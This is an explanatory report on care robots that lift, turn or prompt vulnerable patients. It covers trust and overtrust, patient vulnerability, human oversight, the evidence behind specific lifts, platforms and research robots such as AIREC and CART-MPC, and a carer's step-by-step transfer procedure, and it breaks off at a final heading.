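# Trust and human oversight in care robots for bedridden and other vulnerable patients

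## What care robots do and why trust in them matters

A care robot is a powered machine with sensors and some automatic control that helps care for a person. Hospitals, nursing homes and private households use them to lift and turn people who cannot move themselves, to carry supplies, and to remind patients to drink, exercise or take their medicine. Many of these patients cannot check what the robot does, and some cannot refuse it. Their safety depends on how well the robot works and on whether patients, relatives and staff rely on it more than its record justifies.

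### A day in bed

A man in a nursing home who cannot roll over after a severe stroke needs help day and night. At night a carer (anyone who looks after a patient, paid or unpaid) turns him every few hours, because skin that bears weight for too long breaks down into pressure sores. Turning or shifting a patient in bed is called repositioning. In the morning a carer washes him, changes his pad, helps him eat and gives him his tablets. Somebody also has to weigh him from time to time, which is awkward because he cannot stand on a scale. Moving him from one surface to another is called a transfer, and he may need several a day. PTR Robots, a Danish maker of lifting robots, listed some examples for The Robot Report: bed to wheelchair, wheelchair to toilet or shower chair, and lifting a patient after a fall.

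Machines can now help with nearly all of this. *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain* reports a Korean trial in which carers used four: an electric lift for transfers; a bed that raises the back or legs and tilts the patient from side to side; a feeding device that the patient controls; and a toileting unit that detects urine and feces, flushes them away, then washes and dries the skin. A lift with a built-in scale can also weigh the patient while holding them. *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled*, in The Korea Times, describes a September 2026 showcase in Seoul where developers presented a capsule-shaped shower chair for bedridden people and a sliding transfer system for cramped homes. For medicine, *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2024) surveys devices that mix infusions, carts that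 bring drugs to the ward and home robots that remind patients to take them.

Sellers and researchers use the word "robot" broadly. The Korean trial describes its transfer robot as an electric mobile lift, which many wards would call a hoist. Buyers learn more by asking what the machine senses and which movements it makes without a command.

### Machines that move the body, and machines that speak, remind or fetch

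When judging a care robot's safety, it is more useful to ask what the patient depends on it for than what job it does in the hospital. Surveys usually sort care robots by job, which helps hospital managers who are counting tasks. Wang and colleagues, for example, group powered patient beds with disinfection robots and delivery carts, and *A Survey of Robotic Systems for Nursing Care* classes both medicine carriers and patient lifts as peripheral nursing work.

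Patients depend physically on lifts, transfer robots and turning beds, which bear their weight. If the machine drops a patient, squeezes him or stops halfway, the harm is immediate, whatever he believes about the machine. Wang and colleagues give sensor malfunction or misperception as the main limitation of Robear, a lifting robot.

When a care robot speaks, gives reminders or fetches things, the patient acts on what it says or takes what it brings. Brenda and Brian Marquis have one such robot, a wheeled machine they call Robbie, in their New Hampshire apartment. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, an Associated Press story from June 2026, Robbie rolls out several times a day to prompt him to eat, drink, exercise or take his medicine. Most of the harm such a robot could do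 would come through the patient's own actions, such as taking a tablet twice or skipping one. The effect may appear hours later, when nobody connects it with the robot. In their entry for Care-O-bot, a home robot that fetches things, Wang and colleagues mention the risk that people will ignore its reminders, but not the risk that someone will follow a wrong one.

These are mostly different products from different makers, though the categories overlap. Feeding and toileting machines touch the body without bearing its weight, and their risks are closer to those of a lift. Robbie's model, the Stretch 4, normally comes with a gripper that can hold out a bottle so a person can drink through a straw. A humanoid robot could in principle do both kinds of work, but the Associated Press reported that humanoids are still far from useful in most homes, and one that tripped could injure a person who cannot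 get out of its way.

### Who is watching while it moves

In operator-directed use, a carer controls each movement, as with a lift that rises only while the carer holds down a button. In supervised use, the robot moves by itself while a carer watches and can stop it. In autonomous use, it moves without a carer watching.

Terms such as "supervised" and "autonomous" describe how a robot is being used at a given time, so the same product can fall under more than one of them. A bed that tilts its occupant on a timer is in supervised use at two in the afternoon, when an aide is in the room, and in autonomous use at three in the morning, when no one else is there. Whether a machine is autonomous therefore depends on staffing as well as design. In the Marquis household, it depends on whether Brenda is at home. She used to order groceries online because she feared leaving her husband alone for long,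 but now she shops in person or goes out to play mahjong. "Robbie's gonna take care of him," she told the Los Angeles Times. The story describes a list of prompts on the wall for exercise, meals, medicine, washing and the evening routine, which is a good deal of help but less than taking care of him.

### Trust and reliance

In plain words, trust is a person's belief that the robot will do what is needed. Reliance is acting on what the robot says or does, whatever the person believes. This distinction owes much to *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They described trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention,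 and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour.

Workload, self-confidence and the effort of getting the machine going also affect whether carers' trust in a robot leads them to use it. A carer who trusts the lift may still move a patient by hand because the lift is at the other end of the corridor. Another who distrusts it may use it anyway because the colleague who would have helped is off sick. A manager therefore cannot tell from a questionnaire about trust what staff do at the bedside.

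People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See gave examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. But in paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

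Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability in that task warrants. Lee and See used the word only for the attitude and called the behaviour "misuse". The broader definition used here includes the behaviour, which is what injures patients. In a supervisor, overtrust often takes the form of automation complacency, the failure to check a machine because it is usually right. The aim is appropriate reliance, in which people rely on the robot for tasks it does dependably and question it on others.

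The phrase "in that task" is the hard part of the definition. Lee and See described trust by its calibration (whether it matches what the machine can do), its resolution (whether it rises and falls as capability does) and its functional specificity (whether it differs from one function of the machine to another). Suppose a bedside robot announces the right hour for a tablet 999 times in 1,000 but picks the right box from the drawer only 950 times. At four doses a day, it would announce a wrong hour about once every eight months and hand over a wrong box about once every five days. A patient who has formed one general opinion of the robot from months of punctual announcements will probably accept the box it hands over.

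In one respect, Lee and See's account of trust fits pilots better than patients. They read the literature as showing that trust matters when people willingly make themselves vulnerable by handing a task to someone else. The man in the nursing home has not handed over a task, and once he is in the sling, the lift holds his whole weight whether he trusts it or not. It is the carer's trust that affects what happens to him. With a robot that talks, the patient's own trust matters again, often when nobody else is in the room.

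### What makes a patient vulnerable

Healthy adults can notice when a machine handles them badly or gives them false information, and they can object, pull away, or call for help. Illness and life in an institution remove these defences in different combinations.

Dementia can prevent a patient from noticing a care robot's mistakes. A patient who cannot remember whether he has had his morning tablet cannot tell that a second reminder is a mistake. This has no simple solution, because the memory loss that makes the reminder useful also prevents him from checking it. Sedation also makes patients less likely to notice problems and, if deep enough, removes all awareness. A sedated patient may not feel a strap cutting into her thigh. Unlike dementia, sedation comes and goes with the dose, so her answers at breakfast are a poor guide to what she will notice in the evening.

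A paralysed patient may be mentally alert but unable to pull away or reach the call button. Hurtig, Alper and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Patient Safety and Patient–Provider Communication*, note that many hospital patients have difficulty reaching the nurse call, telling staff about pain, or both. Many have this difficulty because of the condition that brought them to hospital rather than a long-standing disability, so they have had no time to practise another way of calling.

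Patients who lose their speech cannot object aloud or shout. *Efficacy of online communication partner training package for student healthcare professionals* reports that aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury, affects an estimated 30–35% of stroke survivors in middle- to high-income countries and directly increases their risk of harmful events in medical settings. The review *Early nursing interventions in post-stroke neurological rehabilitation* treats communication as a safety measure because a patient who cannot report pain, breathlessness, fear, dizziness or a misunderstanding is more likely to suffer preventable harm. It recommends that the team write down one agreed method of communication and that nurses report any change in how reliable the patient's yes and no are. This reliability also matters for talking robots. Robbie's exercise prompt ends by asking for a yes or no,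 but a reply from a patient who mixes the two up is not evidence that he agrees.

The effect of pain is less obvious. A patient who hurts with every movement will cry out during a good transfer as well as a bad one, so the carer can't tell from the cries that something has gone wrong. The patient may also hold still when he should pull away, because pulling away hurts too.

Depending on an institution can keep people from complaining even when they are able to speak. Residents in *Choice on the menu in residential aged care* described holding back complaints, or seeing others do so, for fear of retribution. Relatives may not speak up for them either. In *Relatives’ experiences with abuse and neglect in Norwegian nursing homes*, most of those interviewed were afraid to give staff negative feedback, although only a few reported retaliation. Neither study concerned robots, but residents who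 are afraid to complain about meals are unlikely to complain about a new lift, and a home that relies on complaint counts may mistake their silence for satisfaction.

### Oversight and escalation

When a patient has lost these defences, another person has to provide them. Oversight is the ability of a responsible person to see what the robot is doing, understand it, and correct or stop it in time. The time available depends on the machine. There may be only a second or two to stop a lift, while a wrong medication reminder can be corrected at any point before the patient swallows the medicine.

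A robot escalates when it hands a decision or situation to a named person, with a time limit for responding and a fallback if that person does not respond. An alarm in an empty corridor is not escalation, because it is not directed at anyone in particular and nothing happens if nobody comes. A robot also needs a safe state, a condition it can enter when something fails without harming the patient. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery cart, but not for a lift holding a patient in the air.

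### Why institutions buy them

A shortage of people to do this work is one of the two main reasons for buying care robots. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Nursing workforce grows, but inequities threaten global health goals* (2025) puts the world's shortage of nurses at 5.8 million in 2023 and projects that it will fall to 4.1 million by 2030. The projected shortage of health workers of all kinds in 2030 has risen from 10 million, as estimated in 2022, to 11 million, according to the WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*. These totals are a poor guide to the typical buyer of a care robot, however. About 78% of nurses work in countries with 49% of the world's population, and much of the shortage is in places where few homes could afford a machine like the Stretch 4, which costs nearly $30,000.

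Japan will need about 570,000 more care workers by 2040, according to a government estimate in the Digital Agency's *Field Productivity Dashboard*. The government pays care facilities a premium for continuing to use care robots and other technology after installation. In England, the vacancy rate in adult social care fell to 6.2% in 2025/26, the lowest in a decade. Citing the workforce body Skills for Care, Peart (2026) reports in *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead* that this is still around three times the rate in the wider economy and that the sector will need 410,000 more posts by 2040.

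The other reason is injury to staff. Employers in US health care and social assistance reported 535,500 injuries and illnesses for 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). That is 3.2 per 100 full-time workers, against 2.3 in private industry as a whole. *Nonfatal Injuries Among Skilled Nursing and Residential Care Facility Workers*, by Saif, Reichard and colleagues, estimates that emergency departments treated 569,800 injuries among these workers from 2015 to 2022. The margin is wide (420,400 to 719,200) because the data come from a sample of about 67 hospitals. Overexertion and bodily reaction accounted for 38% of the injuries, but that category includes repetitive motion and awkward postures, so it is not a count of injuries from lifting patients. Across all US private industry in 2023–24, overexertion and related causes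 led to a median of 24 days lost or restricted, against 14 for all causes, according to an earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics release.

Nursing organisations in Britain and Australia have campaigned since the 1990s for "no lift" policies, under which carers use a device instead of lifting patients by hand, according to *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device introducing direct touch*. However, *Motion Analysis and Tactile-Based Impedance Control of the Chest Holder*, a paper on a transfer robot, cites a report that in many cases patient lifts did not reduce the physical burden on carers, and notes that transfer devices take considerable time and space.

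Makers of lifting robots appeal to both motives. PTR Robots told The Robot Report that its machine reduces both strain and the need to rely on colleagues, which is attractive to a short-staffed ward. But when two carers did a transfer together, one could watch the patient's face while the other worked the lift. A home that sends one carer with a robot has to decide who will watch the patient.

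## Choosing a machine to lift, turn or weigh a patient

The choice of machine largely determines how many carers a transfer takes and what they are free to watch. It also affects how much anyone knows about the risks, because these machines are at very different stages of development. Staff use deployed machines on patients as part of ordinary care. Machines on trial also handle patients, but researchers or the maker are still changing them or comparing them with older methods. Demonstrated machines have done the task for their builders, usually with a mannequin in a room the builders arranged, though they often look the most impressive on video.

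### Hoists and mobile lifting robots

A hoist lifts a patient in a sling, a sheet of strong fabric with straps at the corners. The carer works the sling under the patient, hooks the straps onto a bar, raises the bar with a button, moves the hoist to the chair and lowers the patient into it. Floor hoists roll on wheels, while ceiling hoists run along a track. Ye, Chen and colleagues note in *CART-MPC* (2025) that the track is expensive and requires permanent changes to the building.

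A hoist's motor carries the patient's whole weight. One common floor hoist, the Invacare Reliant 450, can lift up to 450 pounds (about 204 kg). The sling has its own weight limit, and the lower of the two applies. Hoists are in routine use everywhere. An operator nearly always directs the hoist, and many employers require two carers for each transfer. A standing aid, which pulls a seated person to their feet, is quicker, but the patient must be able to put weight on at least one leg and follow an instruction to hold on.

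The PTR lifting robot does the same transfers as a hoist, and a carer still has to prepare the patient and direct the lift. Its maker claims that it makes carers less dependent on colleagues, so a buyer should ask for the rated load in writing and the name of a ward that has used the robot for a year.

### Lateral transfer platforms

A lateral transfer moves a patient who is lying down from one flat surface to another, such as from a bed to a stretcher. Staff usually do it by hand with a sliding sheet or board. The ALTA Platform, from the Canadian company Able Innovations, looks much like a hospital bed and does the sliding itself. According to the University of Ottawa's *Robotic Platform Eases Patient Transfers at Bruyère Health*, the platform rolls under the patient, checks the alignment and completes the transfer, adjusting to the patient's position as it goes. Its software combines fixed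 rules with machine learning to recognise the scene and check that conditions are safe before each step. This report classes it as supervised use because one trained operator starts and directs the transfer, which used to take two or three people.

ALTA is deployed at least at Bruyère Health in Ottawa. AGE-WELL, a Canadian research network that helped fund the work, reports in *Bruyère Procures Innovative Patient Transfer Technology by Able Innovations* that the hospital compared ALTA with existing methods in its complex care units in the summer of 2022. Bruyère ordered four units in March 2023, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Bruyère acquires new patient transfer devices* (2023). Its status elsewhere is less clear. In April 2025 Able Innovations described the platform as "being evaluated and deployed" across five Canadian providers, which could cover both purchases and trials.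 Able Innovations (2026) announced in March that Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts was the first in the United States to adopt ALTA, with new working routines still to be developed.

The company and the university name only flat surfaces: beds, stretchers, imaging tables and operating tables. A ward that wants to move patients into wheelchairs will still need a hoist. The March announcement gives no weight limit. The platform is much heavier than an ordinary hospital trolley, according to Carleton University's *Able Innovations*, a page on the university's joint projects with the company. It therefore needs powered assistance to drive, and a buyer should check doorways, lifts and storage space first.

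Bruyère's innovation lead told the University of Ottawa that testing of ALTA had shown "about five times lower shear forces" than lift-and-slide methods. Shear is the force that drags along the skin's surface, as when someone pulls a sheet from under a patient, and it can tear fragile skin. The university's article attributes the figure to a 2024 conference paper, *Measurement of Dynamic Forces Applied to Skin During Lateral Patient Transfers* by Masson, Larivière-Chartier and colleagues. The article omits details a buyer needs to interpret the figure: who or what lay on the platform, how heavy they were, where the sensors were, which sliding method was used for comparison, and whether the figure is a peak or an average. Until a hospital has those details from the paper, it should treat the figure as a reason to look further.

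Even if the fivefold figure is sound, it would not mean one-fifth as many skin injuries, because pressure, moisture and time in bed also damage skin. It also would not show how ALTA compares with a hoist. Carleton University lists a separate 2021 paper on the forces that sling lifts apply. The laboratory that made these measurements developed its skin sensor with Able Innovations, and one stated aim was to ensure that the company's system works within a safe range. This is a normal way to engineer a safe device, but repeat measurements by a group with no part in the design would be stronger evidence.

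There is even less evidence on staffing. The Bruyère pilot was designed to measure how many people and how much time ALTA needed compared with transfer boards and lifts, and to calculate the costs. Staff reported faster transfers and less strain, but the hospital's public account doesn't include the transfer times.

### Beds and frames that turn or weigh

Some patients need repositioning far more often than they need a transfer. A self-turning bed tilts the patient to one side, either by moving hinged sections of the frame or by inflating air cells under half the mattress. The Korean trial described earlier used this kind of bed. The bed carries the patient's weight all the time, so the relevant weight limit is the bed's own. No carer has to lift the patient, and makers sell such beds for ordinary use. Before the bed moves, someone still has to check that no arm lies against the rail and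 no tube will pull.

A turning frame holds the patient between two padded surfaces and rotates the whole assembly, which keeps the spine straight. Spinal units and operating theatres have used such frames for decades. They need trained staff at the patient's side throughout, and they suit few people in a nursing home.

Staff can weigh a patient with a hoist that has a built-in scale, a frame or stretcher that rests on load sensors, or a bed with built-in sensors. The bed is the gentlest because nobody has to move the patient, but its reading includes anything else lying on it.

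Some products in this area do not handle patients. The hospital robot that the German company Neura presented in 2026 moves only empty beds. It may save porters a lot of pushing, but it is in the same category as delivery carts.

### Robots with arms

For about twenty years, engineers in Japan have been building robots that lift people in their arms. The best-known series comes from the research institute RIKEN and its industrial partner. RIBA (2009) could lift a person of up to 61 kg, and RIBA-II (2011) up to 80 kg. Robear followed in 2015. The newest successor to these robots can lift less weight than any of the three.

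None of these robots reached the market. Ye and colleagues attribute this to safety and the robots' large size, and note that real care settings do not use them. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) adds that the Japanese robots of 2006 to 2015 followed a movement that engineers had set in advance. A carer still had to do key parts of the job, such as lifting the legs, and make fine adjustments for the patient's height. A nursing home would thus still have needed a carer in the room, as it would with a hoist, which cost much less.

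AIREC, a wheeled humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo, is the latest attempt. Miller and colleagues claim it is the first humanoid to move a medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair with no human help during the movement. Their paper is more modest than the news in November 2026, which made the robot look nearly ready for the ward.

### How AIREC learned to lift

The robot has 35 joints and wheel movements to control. The researchers used reinforcement learning instead of programming each one. In this method, a program tries movements, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase that reward. Training took place entirely in simulation, with 2,048 copies of the scene running at once, and took about an hour on a single graphics card.

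There are two transfer tasks. In the near task the wheelchair stands beside the bed, and in the far task it is further away with an obstacle in between. The simulated patient is 155 cm tall, has 15 joints and weighs between 11 and 33 kg.

A program rewarded only for getting the person closer to the chair can learn to move them in alarming ways. As a comparison, the researchers trained such a program five times on the far task. One version succeeded. Of the other four, one carried the person upside down by the ankles, two threw the person overhead, and one flipped the person through a full circle.

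Miller and colleagues prevented this with three additions. The first rewards the robot for keeping points on its body near matching points on the patient's shoulders, thighs and waist. Another gives it a rough path for the patient to follow, as a hint it may later abandon. The third is a gate that switches off the reward for progress along the path when the arms drift away from the body. Together they make up the guidance part of the reward:

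guidance = closeness + *g* × progress along the path, where *g* = 1 / (1 + e^((*d* − 0.3)/*k*))

Here *d* is the largest distance, in metres, between the robot's hands and forearms and their matching points on the patient, and *k* sets how sharply the gate falls as *d* increases. The gate is one half at 30 cm and close to zero well beyond that, so the robot gets almost no reward for throwing the patient towards the chair.

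Most of the reward comes from placing the patient accurately, staying upright and returning to a resting posture while the patient remains seated. No term measures pressure on the body, and comfort is reflected only in the designers' choice of where the arms should stay close.

With these additions, all five training runs carried the patient in much the same way in both tasks. The paper's main score is the total reward, averaged over the five runs. It is useful for ranking programs but does not measure the percentage of patients who end up safely in the chair. The researchers also varied the patient's weight and height in separate tests. The simulated robot still finished in most cases at the extremes of height, though people near 180 cm barely fitted the compact Japanese wheelchair. In a further test, the researchers imitated spasms by shoving the simulated patient's chest with 300 to 500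 newtons, about three times a second on average. The program learned to hold the patient more tightly, which guards against a fall but can harm old skin, a risk the simulation did not include.

### What AIREC did with a real mannequin

The physical trials took place in a replica bedroom with a hospital bed and a standard wheelchair. The mannequin was 155 cm tall and weighed 15 kg, about as much as a three-year-old child. Its joints moved realistically, but the researchers loosely wrapped its wrists together and its knees together to simplify the task.

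The robot worked "open-loop", meaning that it replayed movements recorded in the simulation, at a third of the speed, without adjusting to what was happening. The bed and wheelchair therefore had to be placed as they were in the simulation. The demonstration did not test whether the program can react to a patient who slips or struggles. AIREC lifted the mannequin, turned through 90 degrees and set it down, with the wheelchair in either of two positions, but it failed on some attempts with the same recorded movement. Miller and colleagues give no success rate for the hardware and state that the demonstration is not a full validation.

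AIREC's more obvious limit is strength. A Chinese press account, APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026), reported that the shoulders were too weak for people above about 50 kg, but the paper puts the robot's maximum load at about 35 kg. By its calculation, each shoulder would need about 375 newton-metres of torque to hold a 50 kg person half a metre away, along with its own 25 kg arm, and only 220 are available. That calculation appears to give each shoulder the person's full weight, but even if the two arms shared the load equally, each would need about 250. Very few adults weigh 35 kg or less, so AIREC cannot yet lift most of the patients it is meant for.

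Stronger motors could solve that, but the robot's safety stops are harder to fix. AIREC halts when its balance point leaves a 12 by 12 cm square or when its joints exceed their limits. The joint-limit stops happened frequently while it lowered the mannequin into the chair, and the researchers could not overcome this directly. Stopping there would not be safe for a patient with a painful hip, who could not hang above the wheelchair until someone came. Remote rescue also looks doubtful, because when an expert tried to do the lift by steering the robot with a puppet-like controller, the mannequin slipped faster than the expert could react.

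Miller and colleagues say the robot needs stronger motors and better safety before it can work with people. They also want touch sensing over its whole body, and they point out that there is no guarantee a neural network of this kind will keep the robot's movements safe if the situation changes slightly. They favor a humanoid because one machine could eventually do many care tasks and go with a person beyond the bedside. That is a reasonable research goal, but it does not give a nursing home a reason to delay buying a hoist.

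### Giving the hoist a helper

Ye and colleagues left the lifting to an ordinary hoist because their robot arm can carry only 5.2 kg. They used the arm for the fiddly task of hooking the sling's straps onto the hoist's bar. They added motors, cameras and a computer link to the hoist and mounted the arm on a powered wheelchair.

The arm moves, then the bar rotates to meet the strap, and the arm moves again. At each turn, the software samples possible movements, predicts how the soft strap would respond, and carries out the movement with the best score. The score is based on the linking number, a measure from knot theory of how far one curve winds around another. This number rises from 0 towards 1 as the strap goes round the hook. The name CART-MPC refers to this alternation between arm and bar. MPC stands for model predictive control, which means choosing each action by predicting its results.

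In simulation, the system fastened a single strap in 82% of trials, compared with 59% when the bar swung freely and 54% when it stayed fixed. With four straps and up to three tries at each, it fastened them all and lifted the patient in 78% of trials. If every try had an independent 82% chance of success, the figure would be about 98%, so straps that are hard to hook on the first try probably stay hard to hook on later tries. With one unfamiliar sling material, the rate fell to 44%. On real equipment with a mannequin, the arm fastened 31 of 50 single straps (62%).

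The linking number can be falsely high when a strap lies close to the hook without being secured. Software that relied on it could report a loose strap as fastened, and a patient could fall from the sling. For a carer at the bedside, this kind of failure matters more than average performance. The carer would have to check every strap by eye and hand, which would reduce the time saved.

CART-MPC also covers only a small part of a transfer. It assumes a passive patient with the sling already underneath. Placing the sling, and moving the patient safely from bed to wheelchair once the straps are attached, remain future work. Still, it makes sense to leave the lifting to the hoist, which has a known load limit and a long track record. Automating transfers this way is much less demanding for the robot than lifting a person in its arms.

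### When finishing the task is not enough

Success rates like these measure whether the robot finished the task, but not how hard it pressed. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) presents a test that scores both. The test simulates a robot bathing a person in bed, with soft tissue that yields and joints that move when pushed. The researchers tuned the softness of the forearm and abdomen to match measurements from a real robot arm pressing on a care mannequin.

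In each of the seven tasks, the robot touches, pushes or scrubs the person's forearm, upper arm or abdomen. The benchmark records whether the robot finishes, the peak force, how steady the force is, how often the robot stops and starts, and how close the person's joints come to their limits. A run counts as safe only if the robot finishes, touches the right part of the body and stays under 35 newtons on the arm or 21 on the abdomen. Both force limits are 35% of published thresholds for the onset of pain.

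He and colleagues ran three control programs 140 times each. The best one used a language model to choose among scripted movements. It completed 72.9% of its runs, but only 56.4% within the force limit. None of its completed runs was disqualified for touching the wrong place, so excess force explains the whole drop. Another program, VoxPoser, completed only 27.9% of its runs, often failing because it pressed too lightly to scrub or push. The third, a general-purpose robot model with no training for this work, completed only one run, and it touched the wrong part of the body.

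The size of the drop depends on how strict the limit is. With the limit set at the pain threshold, the best program's safe rate was 72.1%, and only one of its 102 successes exceeded that limit. The lower limit is a sensible precaution for patients who cannot say that something hurts. These limits and rates don't transfer directly to lifting, where the forces are far larger and spread over more of the body. But a maker who offers a buyer a completion rate should also be able to give the force on the patient, where it acts, and how it was measured.

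### Matching the machine to the patient

The weight limits in the table are starting points. The limits marked on the machine and sling being used always take precedence, as does an assessment of the individual patient.

| Patient | Task | Machine | Staff needed | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can stand on at least one leg and follow instructions | Bed to chair or toilet | Standing aid | Usually one carer | Routine use |
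| Cannot stand; often up to about 200 kg | Bed to wheelchair, toilet or shower chair | Floor or ceiling hoist | One or two carers, depending on the patient and local rules | Routine use over decades |
| Cannot stand; within the maker's rated load | As for a hoist, and lifting after a fall | PTR lifting robot | One carer, by the maker's account | Mainly the maker's statements |
| Lying flat; weight limit to be had from the maker | Bed to stretcher or imaging table | ALTA Platform | One trained operator | In use at Bruyère and adopted at Lahey; staff reports; shear measurements by Masson and colleagues, from a laboratory that works with the maker |
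| Cannot turn over in bed | Repositioning | Self-turning bed | No one to lift; a carer to check limbs, tubes and skin | Routine use |
| Needs the spine kept straight | Turning face up or face down | Turning frame | Trained staff throughout | Specialist use over decades |
| Cannot stand on a scale | Weighing | Bed with sensors, or hoist or frame with a scale | As for the bed, hoist or frame | Routine use |
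| No patients yet; maximum load about 35 kg | Bed to wheelchair in the robot's arms | AIREC | Researchers only | Simulation and a 15 kg mannequin; Miller and colleagues give no hardware success rate |
| No patients yet | Fastening sling straps to a hoist | CART-MPC | Researchers only | Simulation, and 62% of 50 straps with a mannequin in tests by Ye and colleagues |

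## Carrying out a lift, a turn and a weighing with a robot

Carers follow much the same sequence whichever machine they use. They check the patient, explain the move and get agreement, place the support, take the load slowly, move the patient, set the patient down and check again. The robot supplies force and some of the steering in the middle of this sequence, but the carer makes nearly all the judgements. Suppose the man in the nursing home who cannot roll over weighs 60 kg, and a carer wants to move him from his bed to a wheelchair with a powered sling lift.

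### Checking the patient and the lines

A care plan describes how the patient usually is, so the carer has to check how he is now. New pain, breathlessness, dizziness or a fresh dressing where the sling will press may be a reason to wait. A lifting robot typically senses load, its own position and perhaps the outline of a body, so it will not detect any of these. Warmbein, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-assisted early mobilization for intensive care unit patients*, tested a robot that tilts patients towards standing in their beds and moves their legs as if they were walking. Staff in two Munich units applied agreed safety criteria before using it. They carried out 90 sessions and had to forgo another 161, including 69 for medical reasons.

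The carer then follows every tube by hand from the body to its far end, including any drip, oxygen tube, feeding tube or urinary catheter. Each needs enough slack for the whole move. The catheter bag must move with the man and stay below his bladder so that urine does not run back. A robot's camera may miss a clear tube under a blanket, and nurses in Munich sometimes trapped infusion lines in the fittings that secure the patient to the robot. A sedated patient will not reach for a caught line as an alert one might. Other signs are a tube that tightens when the body moves, a pump alarm or blood at the dressing.

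### Explaining the move

The carer tells the man what will touch him, from which side and how it will feel, and agrees with him on a signal for "stop" that he can still make, such as a blink or a squeeze of the hand. If he cannot decide for himself, the person legally entitled to decide for him must agree to the robot beforehand. The carer still explains each move and treats stiffening, crying or pushing away as a refusal for now. In Munich, 30 of the missed sessions were due to the patients' own wishes.

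Giving a patient proper warning is harder with a robot arm than with a hoist. Researchers in Oldenburg, Germany, built an arm that holds a patient on their side while a nurse washes the back. A second nurse, watching through cameras from another room, chooses where on the body the arm should press, and the arm plans its own path there. Sixteen nurses and nursing students tried it on a 79 kg mannequin. Their most persistent worry was that they could not predict the arm's path from the bedside. One trainee feared that an older patient who no longer takes in explanations might panic if the nurse could not say where the arm would come from, and added that a nurse who does not know what the robot will do next can do little to control the situation. The software previewed the arm's final position but not its path, and the preview appeared on the remote nurse's screen.

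It is sensible for the robot to follow the same path every time and approach slowly from a side the patient can see, and for the carer at the bedside to start each stage. Panic shows as fast breathing, staring or grabbing. A patient who grabs the lifting bar can trap his fingers, so the carer gives him something else to hold, or crosses the patient's arms if that is comfortable for him.

### Placing the support and taking the load

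To place the sling, the carer rolls the patient to one side and then the other, smooths the fabric and brings the leg straps under the thighs. A crease in the fabric becomes a hard ridge under the patient's weight, and a strap can pinch a fold of skin. If the sling sits too low, the patient's hips can slide out. A robot can measure the tension in a strap but is unlikely to detect a crease or pinched skin under it.

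Robot arms raise the same problem of where to press. The Oldenburg researchers left the choice of contact point to a nurse because the areas to avoid differ between patients, depending on pain, surgical wounds and pressure sores. Connections also need checking, as the handling errors in Munich included failures to connect the robot properly to the bed.

Next, the carer raises the bar until the straps are taut, pauses, lifts the man a few centimetres clear of the mattress and pauses again. If he is slipping, his hips or head will move against the fabric, or one side of the sling will hang lower than the other. The carer checks for slipping at this height because the man can go straight back down.

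If the lift has a built-in scale, a carer can use the reading as a check, even if the robot's software does not. For a 60 kg patient, the display should settle near 60 kg plus the weight of the sling. If it settles at 45 kg, a heel or hip is probably still resting on the bed. If it climbs to 75 kg, the sling may be pulling on something else, such as a tucked-in sheet or a bed rail.

### Moving and turning

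The robot controls height, speed and sometimes the path, while the carer stays where they can see the man's face. The carer keeps the lift low, steadies the sling with one hand and watches his breathing, his limbs and the tubes. Loose elbows and feet are the most likely to hit a door frame or the lift's mast.

Software can enforce some safety limits while the robot moves. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes such limits for robots that feed people, prepare food or do similar tasks. One rule sets a minimum distance between robot and person, for example 10 cm while the robot is cutting with a knife. The software lowers the maximum approach speed as the robot nears that distance and blocks any command that would bring it closer.

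A lifting robot has to touch the patient, so its limits must be on force, speed or joint angle. The Oldenburg arm was limited to 20 newtons (about the weight of 2 kg) while approaching the patient and 110 newtons while holding the patient. Such limits do not account for a healing wound. Wu and colleagues point out that the people who most need physical help are the least represented in the data robots learn from. A carer should therefore be wary of automatic positioning when a patient has an amputation, a curved spine or limbs that no longer straighten.

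Turning a patient in bed raises them less than a lift does but causes more rubbing against the sheet. If the shoulders roll and the hips stay where they are, the trunk twists and the sheet drags on the skin, and the carer will see the sheet bunching up. Behrens and Kowalski (2023) tested a robot arm that helps a nurse turn a patient and then sit them up, as part of the German project AdaMeKoR. The nurse first raises the patient's shoulder slightly so that the padded end of the arm can get behind it. The nurse and the robot then roll the patient onto one side. The robot holds that position while the nurse brings the legs over the edge of the bed, then supports the back as the nurse raises the patient to sitting.

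In this test, the robot sometimes moved too fast and the nurse sometimes began too early, so the nurse took load that the robot should have carried. A human operator triggered each part of the robot's movement. In ordinary use, the person with their hands on the patient should give that command.

### Setting down and checking again

Before lowering the man, the carer locks the wheelchair's brakes and lines up his hips with the back of the seat. If he lands too far forward, someone will have to pull him back, which drags his skin across the cushion. The robot controls the speed of the descent and may sense when the load has gone. An unloaded bar shows only that the chair is carrying his weight, and he could still be sitting on his hand or on the front edge of the seat. The carer unhooks the straps once they are slack and the man has stopped sliding.

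Last, the carer checks his skin, breathing and comfort. The carer looks at the thighs, lower back and anywhere a strap or robot arm pressed. Redness that stays when a finger presses on it is a warning sign, and on dark skin warmth or hardness may be easier to notice. The carer compares his breathing with how it was before the move, makes sure the catheter is draining, and asks about pain or looks for it in his face. The carer also checks for tiredness, which interrupted or ended four of the Munich sessions.

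### Letting the force on the patient steer the robot

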